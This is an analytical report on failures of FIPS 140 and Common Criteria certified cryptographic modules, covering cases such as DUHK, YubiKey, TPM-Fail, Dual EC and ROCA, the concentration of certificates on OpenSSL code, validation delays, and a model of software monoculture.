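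Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, read the public security policies for products from 288 vendors to find which vendors had built K into their products. The policies from 127 vendors did not mention the key, those from 149 described a safe way of generating it, and those from 12 described a fixed key. One policy called the key "Hard-coded in the module".

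The researchers could obtain the software for only one of the twelve, the Fortinet firewall system FortiOS 4. Two builds used the same key for their random number generator, and it was a sample value from NIST's testing documents. When the firewall's VPN sets up a connection, it sends some random numbers unencrypted and then uses the same generator to make the secret for that connection, so an eavesdropper could calculate the secret within seconds. An internet scan found 23,517 devices with Fortinet's default TLS certificate whose generator the researchers could reconstruct. SecurityWeek reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

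Some of the other eleven vendors may not have been vulnerable. BeCrypt said the fixed key in its module was only for self-tests. Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would struggle to reach it. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its policy but could not find the source code to check.

In this case the laboratories could have found the problem by reading the vendors' documents. Tests on the outputs alone would have missed it, because the outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know K. NIST told Cohney and colleagues that testing suffered from conflicts of interest, because vendors pay the laboratories, and was limited by the staff's skills and workload. NIST was moving to automated testing to address this, but in 2025 it still described validation as "heavily manual".

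The twelve vendors seem to have made the same mistake independently. They shared a specification rather than a library, so having twelve implementations did not protect their users. Cohney and colleagues also checked the X9.31 code in OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, and found fixed keys used only for testing. A vendor that had copied OpenSSL's generator properly would have been safer than one that followed NIST's description and made a poor choice where it left a detail unspecified.

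The researchers reported the problem to Fortinet in October 2016, and the company released a corrected version in November. Fortinet lists only versions 4.3.0 to 4.3.18 of FortiOS as affected, and the next major version, released in 2012, had dropped the generator. NIST was much slower. It had a newer family of generators by 2006, deprecated X9.31 in 2011 and removed it from the approved list in January 2016, almost 18 years after the published warning. Between 2008 and 2016, 47% of its random-number certificates were still for X9.31. Kelsey, who had by then joined NIST and helped to write the replacement standard, was surprised to learn in 2016 that products still used X9.31.

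### The YubiKey FIPS recall, 2019

A YubiKey is a device that people plug into a computer to log in or sign files. Yubico sold a FIPS series for government customers alongside its ordinary models. In March 2019 it found that two firmware versions in that series, 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, produced partly predictable random numbers just after the device was plugged in.

FIPS 140 requires a module to test itself when it powers up. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the tests left predictable data in the buffer that held random numbers, and the first operations after power-up used that data. Later operations were unaffected.

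The danger was greatest for ECDSA, a common signature method that needs a new secret random number, called a nonce, for every signature. Up to 80 of the nonce's 256 bits could be predictable, and an attacker who collected several such signatures could calculate the private key. RSA keys generated on the device could also contain up to 80 predictable bits, but Yubico did not think this was enough to break a key of 2048 bits or more. To impersonate someone logging in to a website, an attacker would also have had to intercept encrypted traffic and know any password the site required.

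808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a blog post, blames the FIPS requirements for the flaw. This is partly right, because only Yubico's FIPS series had it, so customers who paid for the validated model got a weaker device than those who bought an ordinary one. But Yubico mistakenly left test data in the random buffer, which the standard didn't require, and the laboratory approved the result. The advisory doesn't explain how the laboratory missed the mistake. A test that discarded the first few outputs, or gave the signature code its own nonces, would not have detected the flaw.

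Yubico had corrected firmware ready on 30 April, about six weeks after finding the flaw, and published its advisory on 13 June. Users can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so the company replaced the devices. The certificate for the old versions was revoked, and according to the advisory, the new version was still going through certification. Yubico's dates suggest that it was shipping replacements before NIST had certified the new firmware, although the blog post claims that they could ship only after certification.

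### TPM-Fail, 2019

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) timed TPMs as they made signatures. Two products signed slightly faster when the nonce began with several zeros: a chip from STMicroelectronics and Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware inside the company's chipsets.

The researchers kept the fastest signatures, whose nonces were probably small, and used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to compute the private key from them. They recovered the key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. The STMicroelectronics chip required fewer than 40,000. They also recovered the key of a VPN server with an Intel TPM by timing 45,000 connections from another machine on the same local network.

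The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ and a FIPS 140-2 level 2 certificate. Nexus Decode's *TPM–Fail* (2019), a repost of the researchers' questions and answers, lists only a FIPS 140-2 certificate for Intel's TPM.

The two certificates covered different things. Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) quotes Greg McLearn, a Common Criteria evaluator, who objected that the scheme "does not imply side channel analysis", meaning a search for secrets that leak through timing or power use. That is true of Common Criteria in general, because the protection profile determines what evaluators check, but the profile for TPMs explicitly requires protection against timing attacks. The evaluators of the STMicroelectronics chip therefore missed a flaw they were supposed to test for, while there is no evidence that Intel's laboratory had to look for it.

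Researchers had known about timing attacks since the 1990s. Intel told Moghimi and colleagues that its TPM used an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library, which suggests Intel might have avoided the problem by updating the library. Lenovo, Dell and HP sold computers with Intel's TPM, according to The Hacker News (2019).

Intel received the report on 1 February 2019 and released a firmware update on 12 November. STMicroelectronics received its report on 15 May, and by 12 September Moghimi and colleagues had confirmed that a new version of the chip resisted the attack.

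### Dual EC, when the standard was the flaw

In each of these cases a vendor made a mistake, though NIST's vague description contributed to DUHK. With Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST had approved, a vendor could follow the standard exactly and still be at risk.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard supplies. Cohney and colleagues recount how cryptographers came to suspect the generator. In 2006 Brown noted that the argument for its security relied on Q having been chosen at random. Shumow and Ferguson then showed that whoever chose the points could have done so in a way that let them know a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knew d could work out the generator's internal state from 32 consecutive bytes of output and predict everything after that, and nobody else could tell from the points whether anyone knew d.

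In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had subverted the Dual EC standard. The original document naming Dual EC has never been published, and Cohney and colleagues cautioned that the allegation cannot be verified. But someone did exploit the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that its ScreenOS firewall software contained a malicious set of points, which probably let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic.

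A laboratory could not have caught this problem by comparing a product with the standard, because the standard itself specified the suspicious points. The certificates were accurate but did not protect buyers. NIST published a version of the standard without Dual EC in June 2015, nine years after Brown's warning.

Few vendors used Dual EC, so the damage was limited. Cohney and colleagues knew of only two widely sold examples, ScreenOS and RSA Security's BSAFE library. Vendors could choose other approved generators, and most did. X9.31 was used much more widely, partly because for years it had few or no approved alternatives.

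FIPS 140 restricts the choice of algorithms more directly than the choice of suppliers. Vendors don't have to use OpenSSL's module, but they must all use algorithms from the same approved list. A weakness in one algorithm therefore affects products that share no code.

### Comparing the cases, and ROCA with Heartbleed

| Case | Certified under | Flaw | Who was exposed | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
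| OpenSSL, 2007 | FIPS 140 | Faulty random-number generator | Vendors using the module or copies of it | Written in 15 minutes, still awaiting approval a month after the report |
| ROCA, 2017 | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | RSA primes with too little randomness | Users of many makers' cards, tokens and laptops | Over 8 months to public disclosure, and no correction possible on many cards |
| DUHK, 2017 | FIPS 140 | Fixed key in the random-number generator | Fortinet customers, and possibly those of 11 other vendors | About a month at Fortinet |
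| YubiKey, 2019 | FIPS 140 | Self-test data mixed into random numbers | Buyers of Yubico's FIPS series | About 6 weeks |
| TPM-Fail, Intel | FIPS 140 | Signing time depended on a secret | Customers of Lenovo, Dell, HP and others | Over 9 months |
| TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | Signing time depended on a secret | Users of computers with the chip | About 4 months |
| Dual EC | FIPS 140 | Possible backdoor in the approved algorithm | Mainly users of BSAFE and ScreenOS | 9 years until NIST removed it |

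ROCA fits the warning about certified components better than Heartbleed does. The flaw was in code covered by the certificates, and products from many companies contained that code. It also lasted because many cards with RSALib could never receive corrected code, whereas operators could fix Heartbleed by upgrading one library.

The chips' certificates probably also made the library more attractive. Nemec and colleagues noted that developers had good reasons to use it, since it offered ready-made functions and protection against physical attacks. A card maker that wrote its own library would have had to build and defend those protections itself.

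But nobody has shown that certification made the card industry depend on Infineon. Infineon was one of the three largest makers of secure chips, a business with few competitors partly because chips are expensive to design. Buyers of its chips did not have to use RSALib, and some companies wrote their own code instead. The researchers found the flaw in only two of the six programmable smartcards with Infineon chips that they collected, and in none of the six payment cards. So ROCA is strong evidence that a flaw in a certified component can spread to many products, but weak evidence that certification causes companies to share components.

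Heartbleed and ROCA also differed in scale and in how hard they were to exploit. Researchers confirmed about 760,000 keys vulnerable to ROCA and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. They found only 15 vulnerable keys among more than 100 million TLS certificates, so ordinary websites were almost unaffected. Heartbleed was easy to exploit against any vulnerable server, while an attacker using ROCA had to spend thousands of dollars on each 2048-bit key.

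Repeated certification may not help much when products share code. In 2024, researchers disclosed another serious Infineon flaw, called EUCLEAK, which allowed someone with measuring equipment close to a device to extract its signing key. According to the blog 808bits, they counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years that had missed it. If this second-hand figure is right, the evaluations were not 80 independent checks, probably because the evaluators looked at the same library in similar ways.

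Nemec and colleagues suggested generating each key with two or more independent implementations, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. In one proposal, the card's manufacturer and its owner each contribute half of a 4096-bit key. This would have protected Estonians from a flaw in one party's software, but it requires changing existing cards and protocols.

### What testing caught

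These cases all come from products that passed validation, so they exclude flaws that laboratories found and vendors corrected before certification. NIST's figures suggest there were many such flaws.

In 2002 the program's director, Annabelle Lee, reported that a survey had found security flaws in about half of the modules submitted and documentation errors in almost all of them, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011) reported that vendors corrected security flaws in 61% of modules during testing, and NIST's *CAVP handout* gave a figure of 8% for individual algorithms. Notes by bubbva (2013) from a conference talk on the program recorded problems in nearly half of vendors' implementations and again gave 8% for algorithms. The laboratories reported the most difficulty with key management, physical security, self-tests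 and random-number generators.

Most of the mistakes that laboratories caught were outside the mathematics, often in the same areas as the flaws that got through. The YubiKey problem, for example, came from a self-test, and DUHK came from the handling of a generator's key.

The figures come from the organisation that runs the program, which has an interest in showing that it works, and from laboratories that vendors pay to find such problems. NIST calls the problems security flaws in its handouts, while the conference notes use a broader term, "non-conformance issues". OpenSSL's self-test bug of 2007 would count as a non-conformance even though no attacker could have used it. Some vendors may also have submitted unfinished modules and relied on the laboratory to find their mistakes, some of which they might otherwise have found themselves.

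The case reports also don't show how certified products compare in general with similar uncertified ones. In the cases that allow a comparison, the uncertified product looks better. Ordinary YubiKeys were safe, and OpenSSL's ordinary library generated RSA keys without ROCA's weakness. But these comparisons exist only because the certified product had a flaw. A comparison starting from Debian's flawed version of OpenSSL, which no laboratory had validated, would favour certification.

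A fair comparison needs a count of all the products examined, including the sound ones, and only the DUHK study comes close to providing one. Of the 161 vendors whose documents explained how they handled the generator's key, 12 (7%) described a fixed key. That figure depends on what vendors chose to write down, and it doesn't cover uncertified products, because their makers did not have to publish a security policy.

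## Concentration and ageing in the validation records

The CMVP's public records cover every module that passed validation, whereas case reports cover only the products that went wrong. Researchers can therefore use the records to count how many certificates share the same code and how often vendors change that code after validation. NIST publishes the records one certificate at a time, which makes them awkward to count, but two outside projects have collected them into datasets.

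### The two datasets

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collects validation records. Its software, introduced in the paper *sec-certs* (2023), copies the CMVP's list of certificates, downloads each module's certificate and security policy, and extracts the text. It also copies NIST's lists of modules under review and in testing. According to sec-certs' *Data*, the collection held 5,486 certificates on 24 August 2026, most of them on the historical list.

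The software matches words regardless of context, so a policy that describes BoringSSL as a fork of OpenSSL counts as a mention of OpenSSL. Some PDFs are broken or yield no readable text. A product that a vendor has renewed several times appears several times.

Ryan Hurst, the adviser to Binarly who wrote about U-Boot, built the second dataset, the FIPS 140-3 Corpus. It covers only the newest edition of the standard and had 854 records in December 2026. For each module it combines the certificate and security policy with the tested environments, firmware versions, algorithms and dates, so users can search all the security policies at once for a component such as U-Boot.

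Hurst cannot see the code that vendors ship, and he may learn little about it from their version numbers, as with U-Boot. He explains in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* that tools that identify components by file name or fingerprint also often fail on firmware, because vendors merge libraries into one large program and remove the names.

Neither dataset records how many customers a module has, so a module on millions of phones counts the same as one that a single agency uses.

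### How many certificates rest on OpenSSL code

*The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications* (Ukrop and Peňáz, 2025) reports a search of the sec-certs data for the word "OpenSSL". The word appeared in the documents of 819 of 5,049 FIPS 140 certificates (16%), including those of about a quarter of the certificates issued since 2017. Of 1,064 vendors, 291 had at least one certificate that mentioned OpenSSL, but only 34 had five or more. For Common Criteria certificates, the share was 17%.

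These figures can be too high or too low, because a vendor may mention OpenSSL without using its code, and a company with a rebranded certificate may not mention OpenSSL.

Some of the copies can be identified by their certificates' end dates. A new validation lasts five years, but a rebranded certificate keeps the end date of the original. hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, an unofficial copy of NIST's records, lists an Amazon module whose certificate was issued in April 2026 and expires on 10 March 2030, the same day as OpenSSL's certificate for version 3.1.2. In the module's name, Amazon states that it is based on OpenSSL's.

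Copying certificates has become common. Of 20 nearly consecutive certificates on sec-certs, issued between 12 and 26 March 2026, only five have a full five-year term. The other 15 end earlier, which suggests that they are copies. Twelve of those end on the same day, 26 August 2029, and belong to companies with little in common, including the medical firm ZOLL, the backup company Veeam and the security company CyberArk.

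The 12 certificates probably cover one module. Forescout's version is called the "Forescout OpenSSL FIPS Module", so the shared code is probably OpenSSL's. If so, 14 of the 20 certificates cover OpenSSL code, although only three have OpenSSL in their names. Two unrelated modules could share an end date by coincidence. The 20 certificates also come from a two-week period and may include a batch that one laboratory submitted together, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate for the whole list.

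| Records | What counts as OpenSSL | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All FIPS 140 certificates, October 2025 | Documents that mention it | 819 of 5,049 (16%) |
| Certificates issued since 2017 | Documents that mention it | About 25% |
| 20 certificates, March 2026 | Names that contain it | 3 of 20 |
| The same 20 | Names, plus probable copies | 14 of 20 |
| Software certificates for the new signature algorithm ML-DSA, December 2026 | OpenSSL, a build of it, or AWS-LC | 4 of 8 |
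| NIST's review queue, 30 November 2026 | Names that point to OpenSSL or a descendant | 17 of 172 |

The queue figure is based on the 172 module names that NIST displayed. Eight contain "OpenSSL", three of them from Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux. Another three are called a "FIPS Provider", OpenSSL's term for its module. Google's BoringCrypto accounts for four and Amazon's AWS-LC for two, and both descend from OpenSSL. Many of the remaining names, such as "Citrix FIPS Cryptographic Module", don't indicate what code the module contains.

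Linux distributions add more certificates for the same code. Reznik said in *Building Compliance Confidence* that Red Hat validates OpenSSL's module with minor changes of its own. Oracle has a certificate for its version, according to atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, and so does CIQ, which supports Rocky Linux.

It seems plausible that a third to a half of active software certificates contain OpenSSL code, but this is a guess from incomplete counts, none of which covers exactly that group. If the rate since 2017 still held, about 210 of Hurst's 854 records would mention OpenSSL. The number that contain its code is probably higher, since the 854 include many rebranded certificates, and OpenSSL is probably more common in software modules than in drives and chips.

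Even half would be well below OpenSSL's share of the public web, where Nemec and colleagues attributed more than 84% of popular sites' TLS keys to it. If validation had been the main reason people adopted OpenSSL, its share should be higher among validated modules than among ordinary websites. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts server keys and the other counts products that include phones, radios and disk drives. But it fits the other evidence that web servers came to depend on OpenSSL without help from FIPS 140.

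The copies make the list look more diverse than it is. A buyer comparing ZOLL's certificate with Veeam's sees two vendors and two module names, but the code may be the same.

### The forks

Two groups of developers forked OpenSSL in the months after Heartbleed and made opposite decisions about FIPS 140. OpenBSD's developers created LibreSSL and removed OpenSSL's FIPS support from it. Ukrop and Peňáz found no FIPS 140 certificate that mentions LibreSSL, though two Common Criteria certificates for products based on OpenBSD do.

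Google created BoringSSL and, like OpenSSL's developers, put the algorithms in a separate module, called BoringCrypto, for validation. By October 2025, 57 FIPS 140 certificates mentioned BoringSSL, and its share was growing. So did 80 Common Criteria certificates, many of them for Android devices.

Amazon later built AWS-LC from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code. By December 2026, AWS-LC had certificates for version 4, and two builds of version 5 were in NIST's queue. Amazon also has the rebranded copy of OpenSSL's module, so it maintains two validated codebases derived from OpenSSL.

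The forks would limit the damage from a bug that OpenSSL introduced after they split from it. They might share an older bug, and could share a newer one if one project had copied the other's code. Among the alternatives with no OpenSSL ancestry, Mozilla's NSS was the most common, with 109 certificates. Libgcrypt had 39 and the Java library Bouncy Castle had 25.

### How long validated code stays the same

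In another Unmitigated Risk post, *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, Hurst reports that 324 of 415 FIPS 140-3 modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. Hurst takes this as a sign that validated code barely changes while researchers keep finding new ways to attack it.

The figure is weaker than it looks because Hurst does not explain how he chose the 415, and many FIPS 140-3 certificates are too new to need an update. The CMVP issued certificate 5188 on 12 March 2026, and certificate numbers had reached at least 5601 by early December. Nearly half of the 854 records in his December dataset were therefore probably less than nine months old. Some of the older modules may have had no flaw to fix.

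Vendors also often replace a module without updating its certificate. OpenSSL has separate certificates for versions 3.1.2 and 3.5.9, so the 3.1.2 certificate can look abandoned even though OpenSSL has released a successor.

A recorded update doesn't always mean the code changed. sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider* gives two validation dates for certificate 4985, in March and November 2025, yet nine months after the second date OpenSSL still listed 3.1.2 as the only version the certificate covered. A better measure would be how many of the modules validated in one year received new code within, say, three years.

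OpenSSL's own releases give a more precise measure of the delay. Version 3.5, released in April 2025, was the first to include post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In October, OpenSSL (2025) announced that it had submitted the module from version 3.5.4. The CMVP issued certificate 5586 in November 2026, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). The whole process took about 19 months, six before the submission and 13 after it.

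The certificate covers OpenSSL 3.5.9 rather than the submitted version, 3.5.4, so the validated module includes fixes for the two 2026 flaws in 3.5.4. Users had to wait 19 months for the new algorithms, but the validated code was probably only a few months old when they got it.

The previous module took longer. OpenSSL started its validation in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025. The validated version, 3.1.2, dates from 2023, so OpenSSL must have changed versions during that validation too.

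sec-certs tracked OpenSSL's entry in the queue, and its record shows where the time goes. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* begins in September 2021 with the module for version 3.0. The module waited 151 days for a reviewer, spent 73 days in review and another 115 while the reviewer and the laboratory settled comments. Almost half of those 339 days passed before anyone at the CMVP started reading. The page gives a total of at least 1,094 days, but the stages start again partway through, so it probably combines several submissions.

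Hurst points out that after a module is certified, each vendor must still package, test and release it. Some vendors build OpenSSL directly into their programs, sometimes with several copies in the same file, so updating the operating system's copy doesn't update the product's. By October 2025 Red Hat was using one validated module for versions 9 and 10 of its Linux system. It came from OpenSSL 3.0.7, released in November 2022. Red Hat may have added later fixes, but the version number doesn't show which ones.

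Browsers and OpenSSL's default settings already use post-quantum algorithms to agree on keys. In December 2026, only 23 of Hurst's 854 records covered ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithm for key agreement, or ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. Six of the 23 covered hardware security modules, the devices that organisations use to guard their most important keys.

### Changing a module that already has a certificate

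A vendor that wants to change a validated module, or run it somewhere new, has several options:

1. **Port it unchanged.** The vendor or the user can run the same module in a similar environment and declare that it still works correctly. NIST (2016) directs readers to its rules for this. The new environment remains untested.
2. **Add a tested environment.** A laboratory tests the unchanged module on another platform, and the vendor makes a separate submission to the CMVP.
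3. **Fix a publicly listed vulnerability.** The vendor submits the correction through a route reserved for such fixes.
4. **Revalidate part of the module.** This is for security-relevant changes that are too small to require a full validation.
5. **Start again.** A large change requires a new validation with the full fee and wait.

OpenSSL has updated a certificate at least once to cover a fix for a flaw. Version 3.0.9 corrected a low-severity bug that could crash the module on 64-bit ARM processors. OpenSSL (2024) announced in January that its existing certificate now covered 3.0.9 as well as 3.0.8. The certificate's end date stayed the same.

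OpenSSL didn't do this for later flaws in the module. It published workarounds, most of which have to be applied by the developers of programs that call the module. For one flaw, OpenSSL tells programmers to check the other party's public key before using it. For one of the slow key checks, they must reject very large keys before running the check. That flaw has a 2023 CVE number, and no validated OpenSSL module contained the fix until November 2026.

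Peter Hesse, commenting on Hurst's post, argued that a vendor that changes the code has to queue again for a new validation, which is expensive and can take a year or more, so "leaving the bug alone is the cheap move". He exaggerated a little, since vendors can fix vulnerabilities without a new validation. But the vendor still has to pay a laboratory and wait for approval, and only the certificate's owner can submit the fix. If 12 companies have copies of one module, a flaw in the shared code could require 12 updates in addition to the original vendor's.

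The quicker procedure also requires the vulnerability to be public. A vendor that finds a bug before anyone else must therefore publish it to qualify, and its customers then run a module with a publicly known flaw until the CMVP approves the correction. This gives vendors the same incentive to stay silent that OpenSSL's developers faced in 2007.

Hesse also complained that NIST's lists don't distinguish a module that a vendor has never changed from one that it has patched eleven times. He was partly wrong, because the records give the date of every update, and Hurst's 78% depends on those dates. But a buyer can't tell from a date alone whether the vendor fixed a flaw, added a platform or corrected the paperwork.

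### The queue and the end of FIPS 140-2

The deadline for FIPS 140-2 made the waiting times more important. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires its providers to use validated modules. In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories, compared with 614 that had completed FIPS 140-3 validation. (It gave the total in progress as 521, although the two figures add up to 519.)

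FedRAMP gave providers three options if their module's certificate was about to expire:

- switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate;
- keep the old module after its certificate moved to the historical list;
- install the new version before the CMVP had approved it.

Providers that chose either of the last two had to track the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP refused to recommend an option and told providers that they were responsible for managing the risk.

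FedRAMP thus put old code with an expired certificate in the same category as new code awaiting one. A patched module awaiting revalidation looks much like the third option, though FedRAMP's answer deals only with the deadline. On that reading, a provider may install the patch, but its records will then show an open vulnerability because the patched module has no certificate yet. A provider that stays on an active module with a known flaw avoids that entry, though its records should still list the flaw.

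On 15 April 2026, NIST's records contained 1,084 active certificates under FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3. There were only 614 FIPS 140-3 certificates by July, so at least 470 of the active ones in April were for FIPS 140-2. Some of these would have reached their own five-year limit over the summer, which probably left several hundred to move to the historical list after 21 September. The active list shrank from 1,084 to about 850, even with the new certificates issued in between.

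OpenSSL lost both of its FIPS 140-2 certificates in the move, and until November its only active module was version 3.1.2. Switching to that module was fairly easy because it works with every OpenSSL release from 3.0 to 3.5. Companies that needed a certificate in their own name had to arrange another rebranded one, and the rush of rebranded certificates in March suggests that many had started early.

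The validation records don't show what buyers did. NIST had warned them that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years. Since historical modules remain allowed in existing systems, an agency could have kept using the ones it had.

The queue has since shrunk. It held 331 modules in April 2026, 244 on 24 July (the date of sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026)) and 181 by 30 November. FedRAMP's figure of 285 may come from earlier in July.

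NIST was responsible for only part of the remaining delay. Of the 172 modules whose status NIST displayed, 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments and 13 for resubmission, so about four in ten were apparently waiting for the laboratory or the vendor. Another 69 were in review. Four storage products from SK hynix had been waiting 11 to 16 months for review to begin, though NIST doesn't start until the laboratory has paid the fee. CIQ's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Status* tells customers to expect NIST's part of the process to take at least 12 months.

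### Flaws found while a module waits

While version 3.5.4 was under review, between its submission in October 2025 and late August 2026, OpenSSL fixed 34 listed vulnerabilities in the 3.5 series. Only two of them were inside the module.

As with Heartbleed, users of a validated module could install the other 32 fixes immediately without affecting the certificate.

Vendors that validate a whole product don't have this advantage. NIST's queue includes Check Point's Gaia OS, Fortinet's FortiGate 7.6 and PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. If such a module's boundary includes all the firmware, any security patch produces a version that the certificate doesn't cover. The customer must then choose between the patched firewall and the validated one. Firewalls process untrusted network traffic, so they are likely to need such patches often.

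Hurst worries most about hardware security modules. Their firmware also has to interpret commands and login tokens, usually in old C code, and mistakes there can let an attacker past the boundary. Outsiders can rarely inspect the firmware, which manufacturers often encrypt, frequently with one key for a whole product line. An attacker who recovers that key can see more of the code than customers can.

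Hurst also argues that AI tools are making such bugs much easier to find. He gives no measurements, but the jump in OpenSSL vulnerabilities in 2026, including the PKCS#7 flaw found with Claude, is consistent with his argument. If tools like these work as well on firmware, attackers will find flaws in products whose vendors need a year to get a fix approved.

### Automating the tests

NIST has already automated one part of validation, the algorithm tests, through its Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). Hesse suggested running these tests after every bug fix and publishing how out of date each certificate is. A vendor could then show within hours that a patch had not broken the encryption.

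These tests are better for checking a repair than for finding flaws such as OpenSSL's timing leaks, which leave the module's output correct.

Automation has made less progress beyond algorithm testing. Reznik listed automated algorithm testing as something vendors could already use, but put a question mark after automated module validation. He hoped for several benefits, including "no outdated OpenSSL with a stamp".

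Faster reviews at NIST would not help modules waiting for a laboratory's answer. They also would not help a customer whose vendor has built an old copy of a module into its product, because that customer has to wait for the vendor's next release.

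## Models and experiments on one shared component against several

A single flaw in Infineon's RSALib affected cards, tokens and laptops from many companies because they all contained the same code. Using several different libraries could limit the reach of such a flaw. The benefit depends on how much worse each library becomes when people divide their attention among several, and on how often different libraries fail for the same reason.

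### A model with one library and with four

Suppose that all systems use the same library, and that each year the library has a 2% chance of a flaw that lets attackers into every system. On average, 2% of systems fail per year, but they all fail together, about one year in 50.

Now suppose that there are four libraries, each used by a quarter of the systems. Each has a 2% yearly chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent. The average loss is still 2% of systems. But more than half of the systems can fail together only if at least three libraries fail in the same year, and the chance of that is

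4 × 0.02³ × 0.98 + 0.02⁴ ≈ 0.00003

This is 0.003%, or about once in 32,000 years instead of once in 50. However, defenders have more frequent but smaller emergencies, because at least one of the four libraries fails in 7.8% of years.

Whether four libraries are better than one depends on how damage grows with the share of systems that fail. If damage grows with the square of that share, the expected damage with four libraries is about a quarter of that with one. But if an attacker needs to get into only one system, for instance to steal a document that many offices hold, four libraries are worse, because a way in is almost four times as likely to exist.

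Each of the four libraries may be worse than the single one, because each has fewer developers, reviewers and testers. If splitting review effort four ways raises each library's yearly chance of a fatal flaw to 5%, the expected loss rises 2.5 times, but the chance that more than half of the systems fail together is still only 0.05%.

The flaws may not be independent either. Developers copy code from one another or follow the same faulty standard, as vendors did with Dual EC. Suppose that each library again has a 2% yearly chance of a flaw, but 30% of flaws are common to all four. The common flaws alone give a 0.6% yearly chance that everything fails together. That is nearly 200 times the figure for independent libraries, but less than a third of the figure for a single library.

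| Assumptions | Average share of systems failing per year | Chance that more than half fail together | Chance that at least one library fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One library, 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Four libraries, 2% each, independent | 2% | 0.003% | 7.8% |
| Four libraries, 5% each, independent | 5% | 0.05% | 18.5% |
| Four libraries, 2% each, 30% of flaws common | 2% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Four libraries, 5% each, 30% of flaws common | 5% | 1.5% | 14.8% |

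In the last row, which combines both problems, four libraries cause 2.5 times as much damage on average as one and reduce the chance of a mass failure by only a quarter. If 40% of the flaws were shared, that reduction would disappear.

The model also assumes that the libraries have equal shares. If one library had 70% of the systems and three others had 10% each, more than half of the systems would fail whenever the largest library did, so the chance of that would again be 2%. Web servers in 2014 were closer to this case. Several TLS libraries did not have the Heartbleed bug, but few servers used them.

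None of these percentages comes from data, and nobody knows the yearly chance of a fatal flaw in a real library. The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter. Using four libraries almost eliminates the largest failures if their flaws are independent, but helps much less if even a moderate share of the flaws is shared between them.

### The argument over software monoculture

Security researchers have argued about a similar choice, with Microsoft Windows as the shared component. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) described Microsoft's dominance as a security risk in *CyberInsecurity*, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They called this a monoculture, a farming term for a region planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

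Seven researchers' main claim, as summarised in LWN's *Monopolies and security*, was that when one system is vulnerable, all of them are. Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, quoted a passage saying that the goal "must be to break the monoculture". EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reported that the researchers wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. They also wanted Microsoft to publish certain specifications. LWN mentions another proposal, to force Microsoft to make Office available for Linux.

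Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake over the report, which the firm said he did not have approval to release. He made the case again in a published debate with Dave Aucsmith, arguing in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse and that monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser to survive.

The numerical model doesn't account for the possibility that a library's chance of a damaging flaw rises with its popularity, because more people look for ways to exploit it. This is one of the reasons for worrying about monocultures. According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, a common product suffers more attacks because attackers prefer products with more victims, and because an infection spreads faster when other machines are likely to run the same product. Popularity also attracts defenders,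 though OpenSSL had very few before 2014.

Critics, including some who shared the worry about monoculture, doubted that using several suppliers would work as a remedy. Bradner (2004) agreed that an organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated suppliers would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three suppliers. He called talk of the dangers of monoculture, some of it his own, "accurate but irrelevant".

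Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 report's seven authors, later listed several flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. The model's rise from 2% to 5% shows the same effect. He also thought two products were little better than one, because biological diversity depends on hundreds or millions of variants. In *Software Monoculture*, he added that a network is mostly as secure as its weakest part, so a second product can give attackers another way in.

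In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that the conventional view of monocultures is oversimplified and misleading. They tried to keep the advantages of both approaches. After considering how attackers would react to each defence, they concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible choice.

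With automated diversity, everyone runs the same program, but the computer varies each copy, for example by loading its parts at different places in memory. An attack that relies on finding code at a particular address may then work on one machine and crash on the next. The vendor still has only one program to review and fix. In the model, each copy keeps the 2% chance, but fewer machines fall to the same attack. Schneider and Lala (2009) described the aim as making it difficult for a single piece of malware to cause widespread damage.

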